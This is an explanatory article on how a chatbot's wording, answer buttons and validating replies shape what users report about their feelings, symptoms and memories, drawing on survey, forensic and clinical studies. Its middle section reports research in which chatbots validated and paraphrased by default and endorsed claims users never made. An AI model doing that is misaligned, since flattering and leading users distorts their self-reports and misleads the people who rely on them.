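# How the questions chatbots ask shape what people report about their own experiences

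## How a question can change a self-report

A self-report is what a person says about their own past, symptoms, feelings, habits or thoughts. Doctors, police officers, survey researchers and therapists all rely on self-reports, and they have learned that the answers depend partly on how they ask. Chatbots, which are programs that converse in ordinary language, now do some of the same work. Most are built on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of human writing. When people tell a chatbot about a bad night or an argument at work, it asks them questions. Elicitation means everything an interviewer does to obtain a self-report: the questions, the answer choices, the replies in between and any summary at the end.

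Suppose somebody types, "I've been feeling off since I changed jobs." "Off" could mean tired, sad, queasy or bored, and "since" could indicate when the feeling began or why. The chatbot's next message will either push the person towards one of these meanings or let them choose.

### Four steps from question to answer

The usual account of how people answer questions comes from survey research. A respondent has to understand the question, retrieve relevant information from memory, form a judgement from it, and fit that judgement to the answers the format allows. The psychologist Roger Tourangeau set out this account in the 1980s in one of the *Background Papers* by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues.

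Tourangeau gives the example of a question about whether the respondent has seen a doctor in the past two weeks. One person takes this to mean the current calendar week plus the one before, while another counts back fourteen days. Even respondents who have the period right may have merged two similar visits into a single memory. They may also be unsure of a visit's date, and people tend to judge emotionally charged events as more recent. Even if they remember and date their visits correctly, they may leave out one that embarrasses them or invent one to avoid disappointing the interviewer. People also don't always take the steps in order, and some pick an answer before the interviewer has finished speaking.

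Those errors could follow almost any question, but a question's wording and whatever came before it can also affect each step. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) describe how this happens with questions about opinions in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*. Their clearest example concerns how people understand a question. They asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. After a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% favoured the bill, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions. When the same inflation questions were scattered through the questionnaire, only 8.8% favoured it. In a repeat with a different unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared when the question included an explanation of the issue. People had apparently used the preceding questions to guess what they were being asked about. "Off" is roughly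 as vague as the Monetary Control Bill, so a user who has just answered two questions about stress will probably assume that a third question using the word is about stress too.

People recall only a sample of their relevant memories, starting with the most accessible, so a question that mentions the new manager will bring up memories of the manager. Earlier questions can affect judgement by supplying a standard of comparison. For example, a user who has just described the friendly old office may rate the new one more harshly. Finally, people edit their answers for consistency with what they said earlier and for how they will come across.

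This evidence is about opinions, some of them barely formed, and a question may not change a person's memory of last Tuesday as easily. Tourangeau and Rasinski add that context effects are hard to predict, sometimes fail to replicate and can go in either direction. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, concluded that the model also neglects motivational and social sources of error, which other researchers have taken up. One rival account emphasizes respondents who do just enough to get through ("satisficing"). Another treats the interview as a conversation with unspoken rules.

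The four steps also help to separate two methods called "cognitive interview". Police use one of them with witnesses, and it works mainly on retrieval. The interviewer helps the witness recall the setting of the event and leaves them in control of the account. The National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, explains in a brief that crimes unfold fast and under strong emotion, so witnesses are unlikely to memorise anything deliberately, and only the later search through memory can be improved. Survey researchers use the other method, also called cognitive pretesting, to test a draft question by asking people how they understood and answered it. *What do you think it means?*, a paper on measurement in health services, gives the example of an item about how many days the respondent has "recently" spent in training on evidence-based practice. Respondents who are unsure what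 counts as recent, or as evidence-based practice, will still give a number.

### From open invitation to leading question

Forensic psychologists, who study interviews with witnesses and alleged victims, sort questions by how much content the interviewer supplies. One widely used coding scheme belongs to the NICHD protocol, a structured interview for child witnesses. *Effects of Delay, Question Type, and Socioemotional Support on Episodic Memory Retrieval* describes the scheme's "invitation" as a request for free recall that restricts the person only in a general way. A "cued invitation" is the same kind of request but starts from a detail the person has already mentioned. The table lists question types from these two to the leading question, each with a possible reply to the user who feels off.

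| Type | Definition | Possible reply | What the reply adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | Asks for a free account and names no content | "Tell me more about that." | Nothing |
| Cued invitation | Asks for a free account of something the person has mentioned | "You said you've been feeling off. Tell me about that." | A choice of topic: the feeling, ahead of the job |
| Wh-question | Asks who, what, where, when or how, for a detail in the person's own words | "When do you notice it most?" | The idea that it comes and goes |
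| Closed question | Asks for yes, no or a choice among offered options | "Is it worse on workdays or at weekends?" | Two candidate answers |
| Leading question | Brings in content the person has not mentioned, takes it for granted, or signals the wanted answer | "The new job is making you anxious, isn't it?" | A feeling, a cause and the expected reply |

The scale is a simplification, because its categories overlap at the lower end. "Closed" describes the form of the answer and "leading" describes where the content came from, so a question can easily be both. "Are you having panic attacks?" takes a yes or a no and also introduces a symptom. "How bad has the anxiety been?" has the form of a wh-question but assumes an anxiety that the user never mentioned. Some leading is unavoidable. A nurse who needs to know about chest pain has to mention it at some point, but it makes sense to wait until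 the patient has had a chance to describe the problem unaided.

In *The question of question types in police interviews*, Oxburgh, Myklebust and Grant (2010) reviewed two decades of work and found that researchers still differed significantly in how they described types of question. Phillips, Oxburgh and colleagues, in *Investigative interviews with victims of child sexual abuse*, use nine types, which they divide into appropriate and inappropriate. They class the echo probe, which repeats the person's words back, as inappropriate because they regard it as a closed question in practice, though they knew that some serving officers think well of it. Under their scheme, "You've been feeling off?" is inappropriate on its own, but the same words followed by "Tell me about that" are a cued invitation under the NICHD scheme.

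Questions are easier to classify reliably when the categories are coarser. In *Automated question type coding of forensic interviews and trial testimony*, Szojka, Yashraj and Lyon (2025) trained a language model on 351,920 questions from interviews and trials in child sexual abuse cases. It sorted them into invitations, wh-questions, option-posing questions (the forensic term for closed ones) and non-questions, with 95% agreement with human coders. When the team reviewed the disagreements, they found that the humans had made more of the mistakes, often by overlooking an invitation. A developer could therefore count the forms of a chatbot's questions automatically, although the method would need checking outside legal settings. The four categories don't include leading questions, which can't be identified by form alone, because whether "How bad has the anxiety been?" is leading depends on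 what the user had said before it.

### What can check an answer

To find out whether a question distorted an answer, a researcher needs something to compare the answer with. For a witnessed event, there may be a recording, or the researcher can stage the event. Brown, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules*, staged an event for 99 children and interviewed them about it, so they could tell which details were wrong. Such a check matters because a person's readiness to answer is weak evidence that the answer is accurate. In earlier experiments they cite, children answered questions like "Is red heavier than yellow?" to please the adult, even when they recognised the question as nonsense.

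Researchers can partly check reports of symptoms and habits against other evidence. A pharmacy record can help show whether someone takes their tablets, and a blood test may help show how much they drink. The collection by Tourangeau and colleagues that contains Tourangeau's model also includes a paper by Kent Marquis on comparing survey answers with official records. Marquis warns that some study designs misestimate the size, and even the direction, of the error in people's reports. For example, a study that starts from a clinic's list of visits can detect visits that patients leave out, but not ones they make up. Marquis also concludes that simple forgetting is not necessarily the main problem in health surveys.

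A person's report of a feeling or thought can't be checked against anything outside the person. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten language models could predict 80 adolescents' answers to eight questionnaires from about 2.4 million private Instagram messages the adolescents had donated. The models did better on matters that leave a visible trace, such as hostile treatment by peers, than on whether the teenager felt supported. A kind message shows that a friend offered support, but the models often took it as a sign that the teenager felt supported when the teenager had reported otherwise. Likewise, a message sent at two in the morning shows that someone was awake, but not that the phone spoils their sleep. Ding and colleagues could score the models only against the teenagers' own answers. No better standard exists for a feeling, and those answers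 were themselves replies to somebody's questions.

All three kinds can appear in one complaint. A contract shows the date of the job change, and a sleep tracker might give some evidence of tiredness, but no instrument can settle whether "off" was the right word. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether a person has a settled account of a feeling before anyone asks for it. The best evidence on suggestion comes from events that researchers could check, but much of what people tell a chatbot is of the other two kinds.

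### A changed answer, memory or view of oneself

Imagine the chatbot writes, "The new job is making you anxious, isn't it?", and the user replies, "I suppose so, yes." Perhaps the question changed only the user's answer: the user wanted to be agreeable and get on to the advice, and that evening tells a friend about being bored. A month later, though, the user might recall feeling anxious in the first weeks of the job, although the chatbot was the first to mention anxiety. Psychologists call the return of suggested details in later reports the misinformation effect, and it may mean that the memory itself has changed. Or the user's memory of those weeks might stay the same while their view of themselves changes, so that they come to think of themselves as an anxious person and interpret the next bad morning that way.

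A transcript of the chat doesn't show which of these happened, because it contains only the answer. To check for a changed memory, someone else has to ask an open question about the event later, when the user has no reason to humour the chatbot. If the user reports the anxiety again, politeness is unlikely to be the reason. Checking for a change in how users see themselves requires questions about the person rather than the event.

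Tourangeau and Rasinski make a related distinction for opinions. Many effects of earlier questions are temporary artefacts of measurement, but some last, as when a question leads people to apply a principle they hadn't realised was relevant. A lasting change may therefore be an improvement. Someone who is asked "Has your sleep changed?" and realises that it has may have learned something true. But for feelings, and for many symptoms, it is hard for an observer to tell an insight from an implanted idea.

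### What a chatbot's turn contains

A chatbot seldom sends a question on its own. A typical reply to the user who feels off might read: "That sounds really tough, and it makes complete sense. A big change at work can knock your confidence. Is it the workload or the new people?" Two buttons might appear below it, labeled "Workload" and "New people".

The chatbot begins by acknowledging, and so approving, an account that the user has hardly begun to give. It then interprets "off" as a loss of confidence and asks only about causes at work. The two buttons narrow the possible answers further, since neither fits a user whose trouble is a sick parent. An evaluator who examined only the question would miss most of the suggestive wording in this reply.

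In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a voice chatbot built on a 2025 OpenAI model interview 15 students about their use of AI, then coded all 428 of its turns. Acknowledgement alone made up 27.1% of the turns, while 7.0% restated what the student had said and only 4.9% asked for more detail about it. The researchers had told the chatbot to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of the turns that included a question included at least two, and students frequently answered only the first. Many acknowledgements also judged what the student had said. When one student described how firms might train staff with AI, the chatbot praised the examples and added that AI "could definitely speed up learning processes", a position the student had not taken. The researchers distinguish praising a person's effort from endorsing a claim, and report that the chatbot often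 did both in one turn. The percentages are a rough guide at best because the study covered only 15 interviews and one model version.

Interpretation is even more prominent when people write about distress. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, collected replies from three language models to 101 posts by people seeking support on Reddit. At least 97% of each model's replies paraphrased the post and about 90% or more validated the writer's feelings, usually at the start. Only roughly 1% to 11% included questions meant to understand the person better. Newer models, tested on 1,000 posts, continued to paraphrase and validate. These were single replies of limited length, so a longer conversation would presumably contain more questions. Even then, the writer would usually read a validating paraphrase of their own story before any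 question.

More recently, chatbots have begun to offer answers as buttons. Anthropic's *Visual and interactive content*, a help page for its chatbot Claude, describes multiple-choice questions, multi-select lists and rankings that users can click or tap, though they can always type instead. The page's example is planning a trip, where offering a choice of budget ranges does little harm. Offering a list of feelings is riskier, because a user who has so far described a feeling only as "off" may adopt the chatbot's words for lack of their own.

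## Closed questions and offered answers

The buttons "Workload" and "New people", offered to the user who feels off, are a short list of answers. In 1979, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested the effect of such a list with a question about what people want from a job. Some respondents chose from a card with five entries: high income, no danger of being fired, short working hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Others answered in their own words, and nearly 60% of their answers matched nothing on the card. *Wiki surveys*, part of the online social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, reproduces both versions of the question.

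A list can also produce answers that hardly anyone would have volunteered. Schuman and Presser asked people what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. Of those who saw a list of answers, 61.5% chose "To think for themselves," while only 4.6% of those without a list gave an answer of that kind. It is hard to say which figure is closer to the truth, because some parents may care a great deal about independence but not think to mention it, while others may have picked it because it sounded good.

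Effortmark's *Book review* quotes Schuman and Presser's conclusion that their results "fail to provide strong support for the superiority of open questions", although they thought that giving up open questions altogether would be a serious mistake. Geer (1991) explains in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* that closed questions took over survey research mainly because open answers cost more to code and analyse. That reason hardly applies to a chatbot, which reads free text anyway.

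### Reminders, limits and hints about what is normal

Specific questions help people remember. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz describes an experiment on eating out in *Assessing frequency reports of mundane behaviors* (1988), a review of how people report everyday behaviour. People who answered separately for Chinese, Greek, Italian, American, Mexican and fast-food restaurants reported an average of 26.0 dinners in three months, while people who answered one general question reported 20.5. The extra dinners may well have been real, but a higher count doesn't prove it. Schwarz notes that researchers often assume that more reports are better ones, and rely on this assumption instead of an outside check.

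The same reminders draw attention away from whatever they leave out. People tend to omit visits to a kind of restaurant that isn't on the list, even when a final question asks about any "other" restaurant. So if a chatbot asks about workload, then colleagues, then the commute, a final "Anything else?" probably won't do much to prompt someone to mention a sick parent.

Answer options also give people an idea of what is normal. Schwarz and colleagues asked 132 German adults how many hours of television they watched a day. One group's options ran from "up to ½ hour" to "more than 2½ hours", and the other's from "up to 2½ hours" to "more than 4½ hours". In the first group, 16.2% reported watching more than 2½ hours, compared with 37.5% in the second. Respondents apparently took the middle of the scale to be the average person's viewing and estimated their own from there.

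Respondents might instead have been embarrassed to choose an extreme option. Schwarz and a colleague tested this by asking American students how much television they, a close friend or a typical undergraduate watched. If embarrassment were the cause, the choice of scale should have affected students' reports about themselves most. It affected those least, shifting the share reporting more than ten hours a week by 32 percentage points, compared with 37 for friends and 58 for the typical undergraduate. Students relied more on the scale when they knew less about the person's viewing. This suggests that reports of a memorable event, such as a car crash, are fairly safe from the effect, while reports of the number of bad nights in a month are not.

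A scale can even change what people think the question is about. When Schwarz's team asked how often people felt "really irritated", those who had options such as "several times daily" later gave milder examples of irritation than those whose most frequent option was several times a year. Both groups had inferred from the options what sort of irritation the researchers meant. The numbers on a rating scale can also change how people interpret a question. In another survey, 34% of people reported high success in life on a scale from −5 to 5, but only 13% did on a scale from 0 to 10, perhaps because a low score means failure on the first scale and merely a lack of success on the second. A chatbot that asks for a mood rating "from 0 to 10" similarly has to make clear whether 0 means a bad mood or just the absence of a good one.

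The scale can also affect later judgments, both by respondents and by people who read their answers. People who reported their viewing on the low-hours scale later rated television as more important in their lives, although they had reported watching less of it. Practising physicians were more likely to recommend medical attention for a fictitious patient who vomited twice a week if that frequency appeared on a scale of low frequencies. A chatbot that passes a ticked frequency on to a clinic should therefore include the options the person chose from.

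The television percentages represent only about 11 people in one group and 24 in the other, so their exact size means little. Replication Index, a blog that scrutinises psychological research, argues that Schwarz and Fritz Strack overstated how much context sways people's reports of their well-being, but that criticism concerns other studies. The response-scale effect also has support beyond the television survey.

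Another problem with yes/no questions is that "yes" is often the easiest answer. Acquiescence is the tendency to answer "yes" or "agree" whatever the question. In one of Schuman and Presser's experiments, most people agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and most people who saw the reverse statement agreed with that too. Some people agree out of politeness or deference. Others are satisficing, since agreeing takes less thought than looking for reasons to disagree. Asking "Has your sleep got better, got worse or stayed about the same?" instead of "Has your sleep got worse?" avoids giving people a statement to agree with, although it still makes sleep the topic.

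### Side effects, asked about openly or from a checklist

Drug trials offer the largest body of comparisons on symptoms. Trial staff can ask "How have you been feeling?" or go through a list of symptoms such as headache, stomach ache and sore muscles. Allen, Chandler and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting adverse effects data from participants in clinical trials*, reviewed 33 studies that compared ways of asking. In the results that allowed this comparison, for every 100 people who would report at least one problem on a checklist, between 12 and 64 would report one when asked an open question.

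The problems people mention unprompted tend to be the ones that trouble them most. Ten of the studies asked the same people both kinds of question and looked at the nature of the symptoms, and in six of them the open question tended to bring out the more severe or bothersome ones. In a study of children on psychiatric medication, 31% of the problems raised in response to the open question led to some clinical action, compared with 12% to 15% of those that came up only under more detailed questioning. But in another study, open questions missed 61% of the symptoms classed as severe or very severe, which people reported only when given a checklist.

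It is unclear how many of the additional reports are true. Allen and colleagues found no evidence that checklists make people report symptoms they don't have, but none of the studies had a reliable standard for detecting such false reports. Comparing the drug and placebo groups provides an indirect test. If a checklist mostly adds noise, it should add about as much in both groups and so make a real side effect harder to see. Three studies found a difference between treatment groups only with the checklist, but another found one only with the open question. The closest to a direct check was a study that compared a checklist with a diary in which patients answered an open question every day. The checklist picked up only a third of the patients with a diary event, and between 10% and 51% of its positive reports matched the diary, which was also a self-report.

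A better result comes from hospital patients. *Questions Used to Elicit Patient-Reported Adverse Events* covers 1,011 reports that patients gave when interviewers asked about specific aspects of their care, specific symptoms, and return visits to hospital. Physicians who classified the reports rejected 10% for lack of evidence and attributed another 7% to the patient's underlying disease. They relied mainly on the patients' own accounts, so they could have accepted reports that were sincere but mistaken.

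People can also report a real symptom but give the wrong cause. *Minimizing Drug Adverse Events by Informing About the Nocebo Effect* describes an experiment in which 70.5% of 44 participants reported at least one of 20 listed symptoms two minutes after taking a supposed medicine. More than half reported a headache. Participants who had more symptoms beforehand also reported more afterwards, so many of them were probably reporting aches they already had. *Experimental Assessment of Nocebo Effects and Nocebo Side Effects* (Faasse, Helfer and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that up to 97% of reported side effects are not caused by the drug, but are either misattributed to it or result from the nocebo effect, in which expecting a symptom helps to bring it on. A chatbot that asks "Have you had headaches since you changed jobs?" invites misattribution, because a user with a long history of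 headaches can truthfully say yes.

Asking about a symptom may not be enough to create it. The 2026 review *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* includes a study in which doctors told men with enlarged prostates about possible sexual side effects, and the men then reported more of one of those effects. In another study, asking chemotherapy patients which side effects they expected did not significantly raise the number they later reported. Two studies of different patients can't settle the matter, but they suggest that telling people about a symptom has more influence than asking what they expect.

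### A worked example of true and false reports

In an invented example, 100 people in a group of 1,000 have had a certain experience. An open question draws a report from 50% of those who had it and from 2% of those who didn't. A yes/no question draws a "yes" from 90% of those who had it and from 15% of those who didn't.

| | Open question | Yes/no question |
|---|---|---|
| True reports, from the 100 who had the experience | 50 | 90 |
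| False reports, from the 900 who did not | 18 | 135 |
| All reports | 68 | 225 |
| Reported rate (the true rate is 10%) | 6.8% | 22.5% |
| Share of reports that are true | 74% | 40% |

The open question misses half the people who had the experience, which makes it look rarer than it is. The yes/no question finds nearly all of them but makes the experience look more than twice as common as it is. People without the experience outnumber those with it nine to one, so most yes answers are false even though only 15% of the people without it answer wrongly.

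If *p* is the share of people who had the experience, *h* the share of them who report it, and *f* the share of everyone else who report it anyway, then the proportion of reports that are true is *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The result depends heavily on *p*. If half the group had the experience, 86% of the "yes" answers would be true, with *h* and *f* unchanged. This may partly explain why the physicians accepted most of the hospital patients' reports, since mishaps and symptoms are common in hospital. If a chatbot goes through a list of rare symptoms with a healthy user, a much smaller share of the "yes" answers would be true.

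A yes/no question is, however, better than an open one for ruling an experience out. Of the 775 people who answer "no" to the yes/no question, 10 (1.3%) had the experience, compared with 50 (5.4%) of the 932 who don't mention it in reply to the open question.

An interviewer can also ask the open question first and then the yes/no question. If everyone who reported the experience in answer to the open question would also have said "yes" to the direct one, the yes/no question adds 157 reports, of which 40, about a quarter, are true. Those extra reports may be well worth having, provided the record shows which reports came unprompted and which came only after the direct question. Reversing the order loses that information, because the direct question introduces the idea before the person has had a chance to raise it.

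Clinical researchers have reached much the same conclusion about the order of questions. Allen and colleagues say that open and specific questions appear to complement each other, but that long checklists take time. UIC Today's *Open-ended questions improve accuracy of patient medication lists* reports research in which starting a patient's history with open questions made the list of their medicines more accurate. In *How experiences become data*, a study of malaria and HIV drug trials, staff asked a general question, then went through a checklist, and then interviewed some participants in depth. Each step brought out new information. This did not change which problems the staff attributed to the drugs, but it might have mattered in a larger pooled analysis.

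### When to ask directly

In an emergency, a chatbot should ask closed questions immediately. If somebody types "my chest feels tight", it needs to find out whether the pain is spreading and whether the person can breathe properly, and it can't wait for them to mention these details unprompted. A false "yes" might lead to an unnecessary trip to hospital, but a missed heart attack could be fatal.

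Some people find open questions hard to answer. An exhausted or very depressed user may reply to "Tell me more about that" with "I don't know", and someone with a poor memory may need a cue to remember anything. A closed question gives them a way to start. But a person who struggles to recall an event may be more willing to accept someone else's version of it, and child witnesses tend to make more mistakes with closed questions than with open invitations. After a "yes", the chatbot can ask for an example in the user's own words. If the user can't give one, the chatbot should treat the "yes" as doubtful, though not necessarily false.

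Even closed questions can miss experiences that people are ashamed of. In one study that Allen and colleagues reviewed, patients on antidepressants reported more sexual side effects on a rating scale than in response to an open question. But in another, on a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, 36% of the patients who described sexual problems in an interview had not reported them on a checklist, and some were secretly cutting their dose. A direct question shows people that they can talk about the subject, but some may also need time and a reason to trust whoever is asking.

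Two papers found no evidence for the common worry that asking about suicide could plant the idea. Gould and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs*, randomly assigned classes of US high-school students, more than 2,000 students in all, to a survey with or without questions about suicidal thoughts. Two days later, the students who had answered those questions were no more distressed than the others and no more likely to report suicidal thoughts. Dazzi and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, reviewed 13 studies and found none in which asking led to a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts.

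Direct questions may also reveal suicide risk sooner. In a trial with depressed adolescents, which Allen and colleagues include in their review, staff at first relied on what patients told them unprompted. After they switched to regular, systematic assessment, they learned of suicidal events earlier in treatment. The change wasn't randomised, so something else may have been responsible. Still, when a user writes "I can't see the point any more", the evidence favours asking plainly whether they are thinking about killing themselves. In these studies, researchers or clinicians could respond to a "yes", and a chatbot needs some equivalent ready before it asks.

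### Answer lists in chatbots

A chatbot can work from a list of items to collect that the user never sees. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Power Chatbots for Collecting User Self-Reported Data*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3, an early large language model, to build chatbots that asked 48 people about their sleep, food, work and exercise. The instructions for each topic listed the items. Sleep had five: bedtime, time taken to fall asleep, waking in the night, getting-up time and a quality rating from 1 to 10. The chatbots collected 79% of the items across all topics, and some participants found the conversations understanding. But a person could supply all five sleep items without mentioning that they have nightmares. Scoring chatbots by the share of items they collect therefore favors chatbots that ask about what the designer already had in mind.

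Researchers have compared question formats more directly in studies of preferences, where they can test the results against people's later choices. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for five minutes about one of three topics: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked some people open questions, asked others yes/no questions, and gave others examples to judge. It then predicted how each person would answer new test cases. In all three topics, predictions based on yes/no questions were better than those based on a paragraph people wrote about their preferences, although the difference for the question about stealing could have been due to chance. Participants also tended to find yes/no questions less tiring than writing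 the paragraph.

The reason may be that people don't always know what to include in an open account. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". The specific case revealed a preference that the general description had missed, much as the list of restaurants helped people remember dinners they had forgotten.

Li and colleagues also looked for signs that the questions had changed people's preferences and found none. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said "yes" after talking to the model with the share among people who had only written a paragraph. This check was coarse because if the questions had pushed some people one way and some the other, the shifts would have cancelled out.

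In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), when a language model predicted people's preferences, open questions far outperformed questions that asked people to choose between two options. But the best results came from a system that kept an explicit estimate of what it didn't yet know about the person and used it to choose its two-option questions. So a closed question can be very informative if the options are well chosen. A designer can usually work out the relevant options when the question is about which articles someone prefers, but a chatbot that has just read "I've been feeling off" can't tell which options to offer.

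Offering options may also affect how carefully people read what comes next. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions, each with two options. Some of its recommendations then broke a requirement the participant had in front of them. For example, someone who needed a lock within a week and had chosen to install it themselves might get a self-installation plan with delivery in two weeks.

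People who had answered the questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, while the others spent 81 seconds. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They were also more likely to accept a fault in a part of the plan the assistant had asked about (60%) than in a part it had not (43%). Being asked about the installation seems to have persuaded some of them that the assistant had it right.

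Part of the overall difference may have been reasonable, because the assistant used people's answers to fit its recommendations to their preferences. Those who had answered got plans that suited them better and accepted more of the correct ones too. Zheng and colleagues compared two-option questions with no questions, so open questions might have had the same effect. They also studied plans rather than memories or feelings. But a chatbot that collects a self-report often ends by summarising it and asking whether the summary is right. A user who has clicked "Workload" may then approve a summary that puts the trouble in the wrong month, because the part about workload looks familiar.

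## Leading questions and planted details

A wrong detail is easier to miss in a question than in a summary the user checks. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed people a silent video of a shop robbery in which the robbers arrived on foot. They then asked some of the viewers whether there had been a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car".

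A witness who answers "yes," "no" or "I don't remember" responds only to the part about the camera and does not challenge the assumption that there was a car. To deny that there was a car, the witness has to object to the question instead of answering it. This assumption is a presupposition, which the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, defines as a condition that must hold for a question to be appropriate in its context.

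One way to find a question's presuppositions is to turn it into a statement and deny it. "There was no camera where the robbers dropped off the car" still implies that the robbers dropped off a car. "When did the anxiety start to affect your sleep?" presupposes that the user is anxious and that the anxiety affects their sleep. A user who replies "March, I think" has given a start date for a problem they never reported.

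Changing a single word in a question can change what people report seeing. In an earlier experiment that Loftus describes, 100 students watched a film of a car crash and then answered questions about what was in it. Some questions used "the" ("Did you see the broken headlight?") and others used "a" ("Did you see a broken headlight?"). Students whose questions used "the" were more likely to report seeing the items, whether or not the items were in the film.

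Wording also affects what people say about their own lives. Loftus interviewed 40 people about headaches, supposedly for market research. Those asked "Do you get headaches frequently, and, if so, how often?" reported an average of 2.2 a week, while those asked the same question with "occasionally" instead of "frequently" reported 0.7. Nobody knows how many headaches either group had. The wording may have changed what people counted as a headache, much as Schwarz's answer options changed what people counted as irritation.

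### Smashed cars and a missing barn

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit", "contacted", "bumped", "collided with" or "smashed into" each other, with nine students per verb. Average estimates ranged from 31.8 mph for "contacted" to 40.8 for "smashed", with "hit" at 34.0. The cars' real speed had less influence. Four of the films showed crashes staged at known speeds, and the students estimated a 20 mph collision at 37.7 mph and one of the 40 mph collisions at 36.1.

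The verb may only have swayed students who were torn between 30 and 40 mph. To find out whether it did more, Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment and asked about something the question hadn't mentioned. After a film of another crash, 50 students answered the "smashed" question, 50 answered the "hit" question and 50 weren't asked about speed. A week later, all of them said whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group not asked about speed. Higher speed estimates explained only part of the difference. Among students who had guessed between 6 and 10 mph, 27% of the "smashed" group reported glass, compared with 9% of the "hit" group.

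In both experiments, the students described the accident in their own words before they reached the question about speed. Loftus and Palmer had no comparison group that skipped this step, so it may have weakened the effect, but it didn't prevent it. Starting with an open question therefore doesn't make a later leading question harmless. Still, 34 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group correctly said there was no glass.

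In a 1975 paper, Loftus tested questions containing plainly false details, whereas "smashed" had at worst exaggerated a real collision. She showed 40 students a video in which eight demonstrators disrupt a class, then asked half of them about the leader of "the four demonstrators" and half about the leader of "the twelve". A week later, the two groups remembered an average of 6.40 and 8.85 demonstrators, respectively. In another experiment, she asked 75 students how fast a sports car was going "when it passed the barn". There was no barn, but a week later 17.3% said they had seen one, compared with 2.7% of students whose question hadn't mentioned it.

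Just mentioning a barn might have been enough to make students report one, if they vaguely remembered hearing about it and concluded that they must have seen it. Loftus tested this with a film, shot from inside a car, that ends in a collision with a baby carriage. She asked one group directly about five things that weren't in the film, as in "Did you see a school bus in the film?" She asked another group questions worded as if those things were in it, as in "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A third group got neither kind of question. The table gives the percentage of each group who said a week later that they had seen each item.

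| Item not in the film | Not mentioned | Asked about directly | Taken for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 6 | 12 | 26 |
| Truck at the beginning | 0 | 8 | 22 |
| Centre line on the country road | 8 | 14 | 26 |
| Woman pushing the carriage | 26 | 36 | 54 |
| Barn | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Average | 8.4 | 15.6 | 29.2 |

Questions that took an item for granted produced nearly twice as many false reports as questions that asked about it directly. Direct questions may have had a small effect, but the difference between students who were asked directly and those who heard nothing about the item could have been due to chance. This fits the evidence on side effects and suicide, where asking people about an experience did little harm. A chatbot that asks "How long have you been anxious?" instead of "Have you been anxious?" takes the anxiety for granted.

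The row about the woman also shows that people report some false details the interviewer never suggested. A man was pushing the carriage, yet 26% of the students who had heard nothing about a woman said they had seen one. They presumably filled a gap with what they expected.

### Altered memory, confused source or politeness

These results are examples of the misinformation effect, which psychologists explain in several ways. One explanation is that the suggestion alters the memory, so the original detail is lost. Another is that people remember both the original and the suggestion but lose track of which came from where. Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, describe how people can lose track in this way. When something comes to mind, people judge whether it resembles a real memory. An imagined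 scene often retains a sense of the effort of imagining it, but people sometimes miss this and mistake the scene for a real event.

The person may instead just be going along with the questioner. Scoboria and colleagues compare saying "I remember" to saying "I confess", which doesn't prove that a suspect believes they committed the crime.

Suppose a film shows a stop sign and a later question mentions a give-way sign. A researcher can ask witnesses to choose between a stop sign and a no-entry sign, leaving out the give-way sign. If the question destroyed the memory of the stop sign, misled witnesses should do worse than witnesses who never heard the suggestion. If they only went along with the question out of politeness, or mixed up their sources, they should do just as well.

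The researcher can tell politeness from confusion by explaining that some questions contained mistakes and asking where each detail came from. A witness who mentioned the give-way sign only out of politeness can then say it came from a question, while one who is confused will still say it was in the film. A witness who never noticed any sign may also have accepted the suggestion to fill the gap, so the choice test needs a comparison group.

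Loftus's experiments did not include these tests, but they do rule out some simpler explanations. Only 10% of the students who had read "twelve" answered twelve a week later, and only 10% of those who had read "four" answered four. Without those students, the averages still differed, at 8.50 and 6.67. Politeness is also a poor explanation for the reports of broken glass, since nobody had suggested there was any. But a student who remembered the word "smashed" could have worked out that there was probably broken glass without picturing any.

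All three explanations produce the same false entry in the record, but they call for different remedies. If the user was only being agreeable, a neutral question on another day may get an accurate answer. If they mistook something the chatbot asked about for something they experienced, it may help to ask how they know it happened. If the memory itself has changed, only a record made before the suggestion can correct it.

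### Planting a whole event

In 1995, Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tried to plant a memory of an entire event. They gave 24 people four stories from their childhood, supposedly all from an older relative. Three were true, and the fourth, about getting lost in a shopping mall, was invented. After a written survey and two interviews, six people reported remembering at least part of the invented event.

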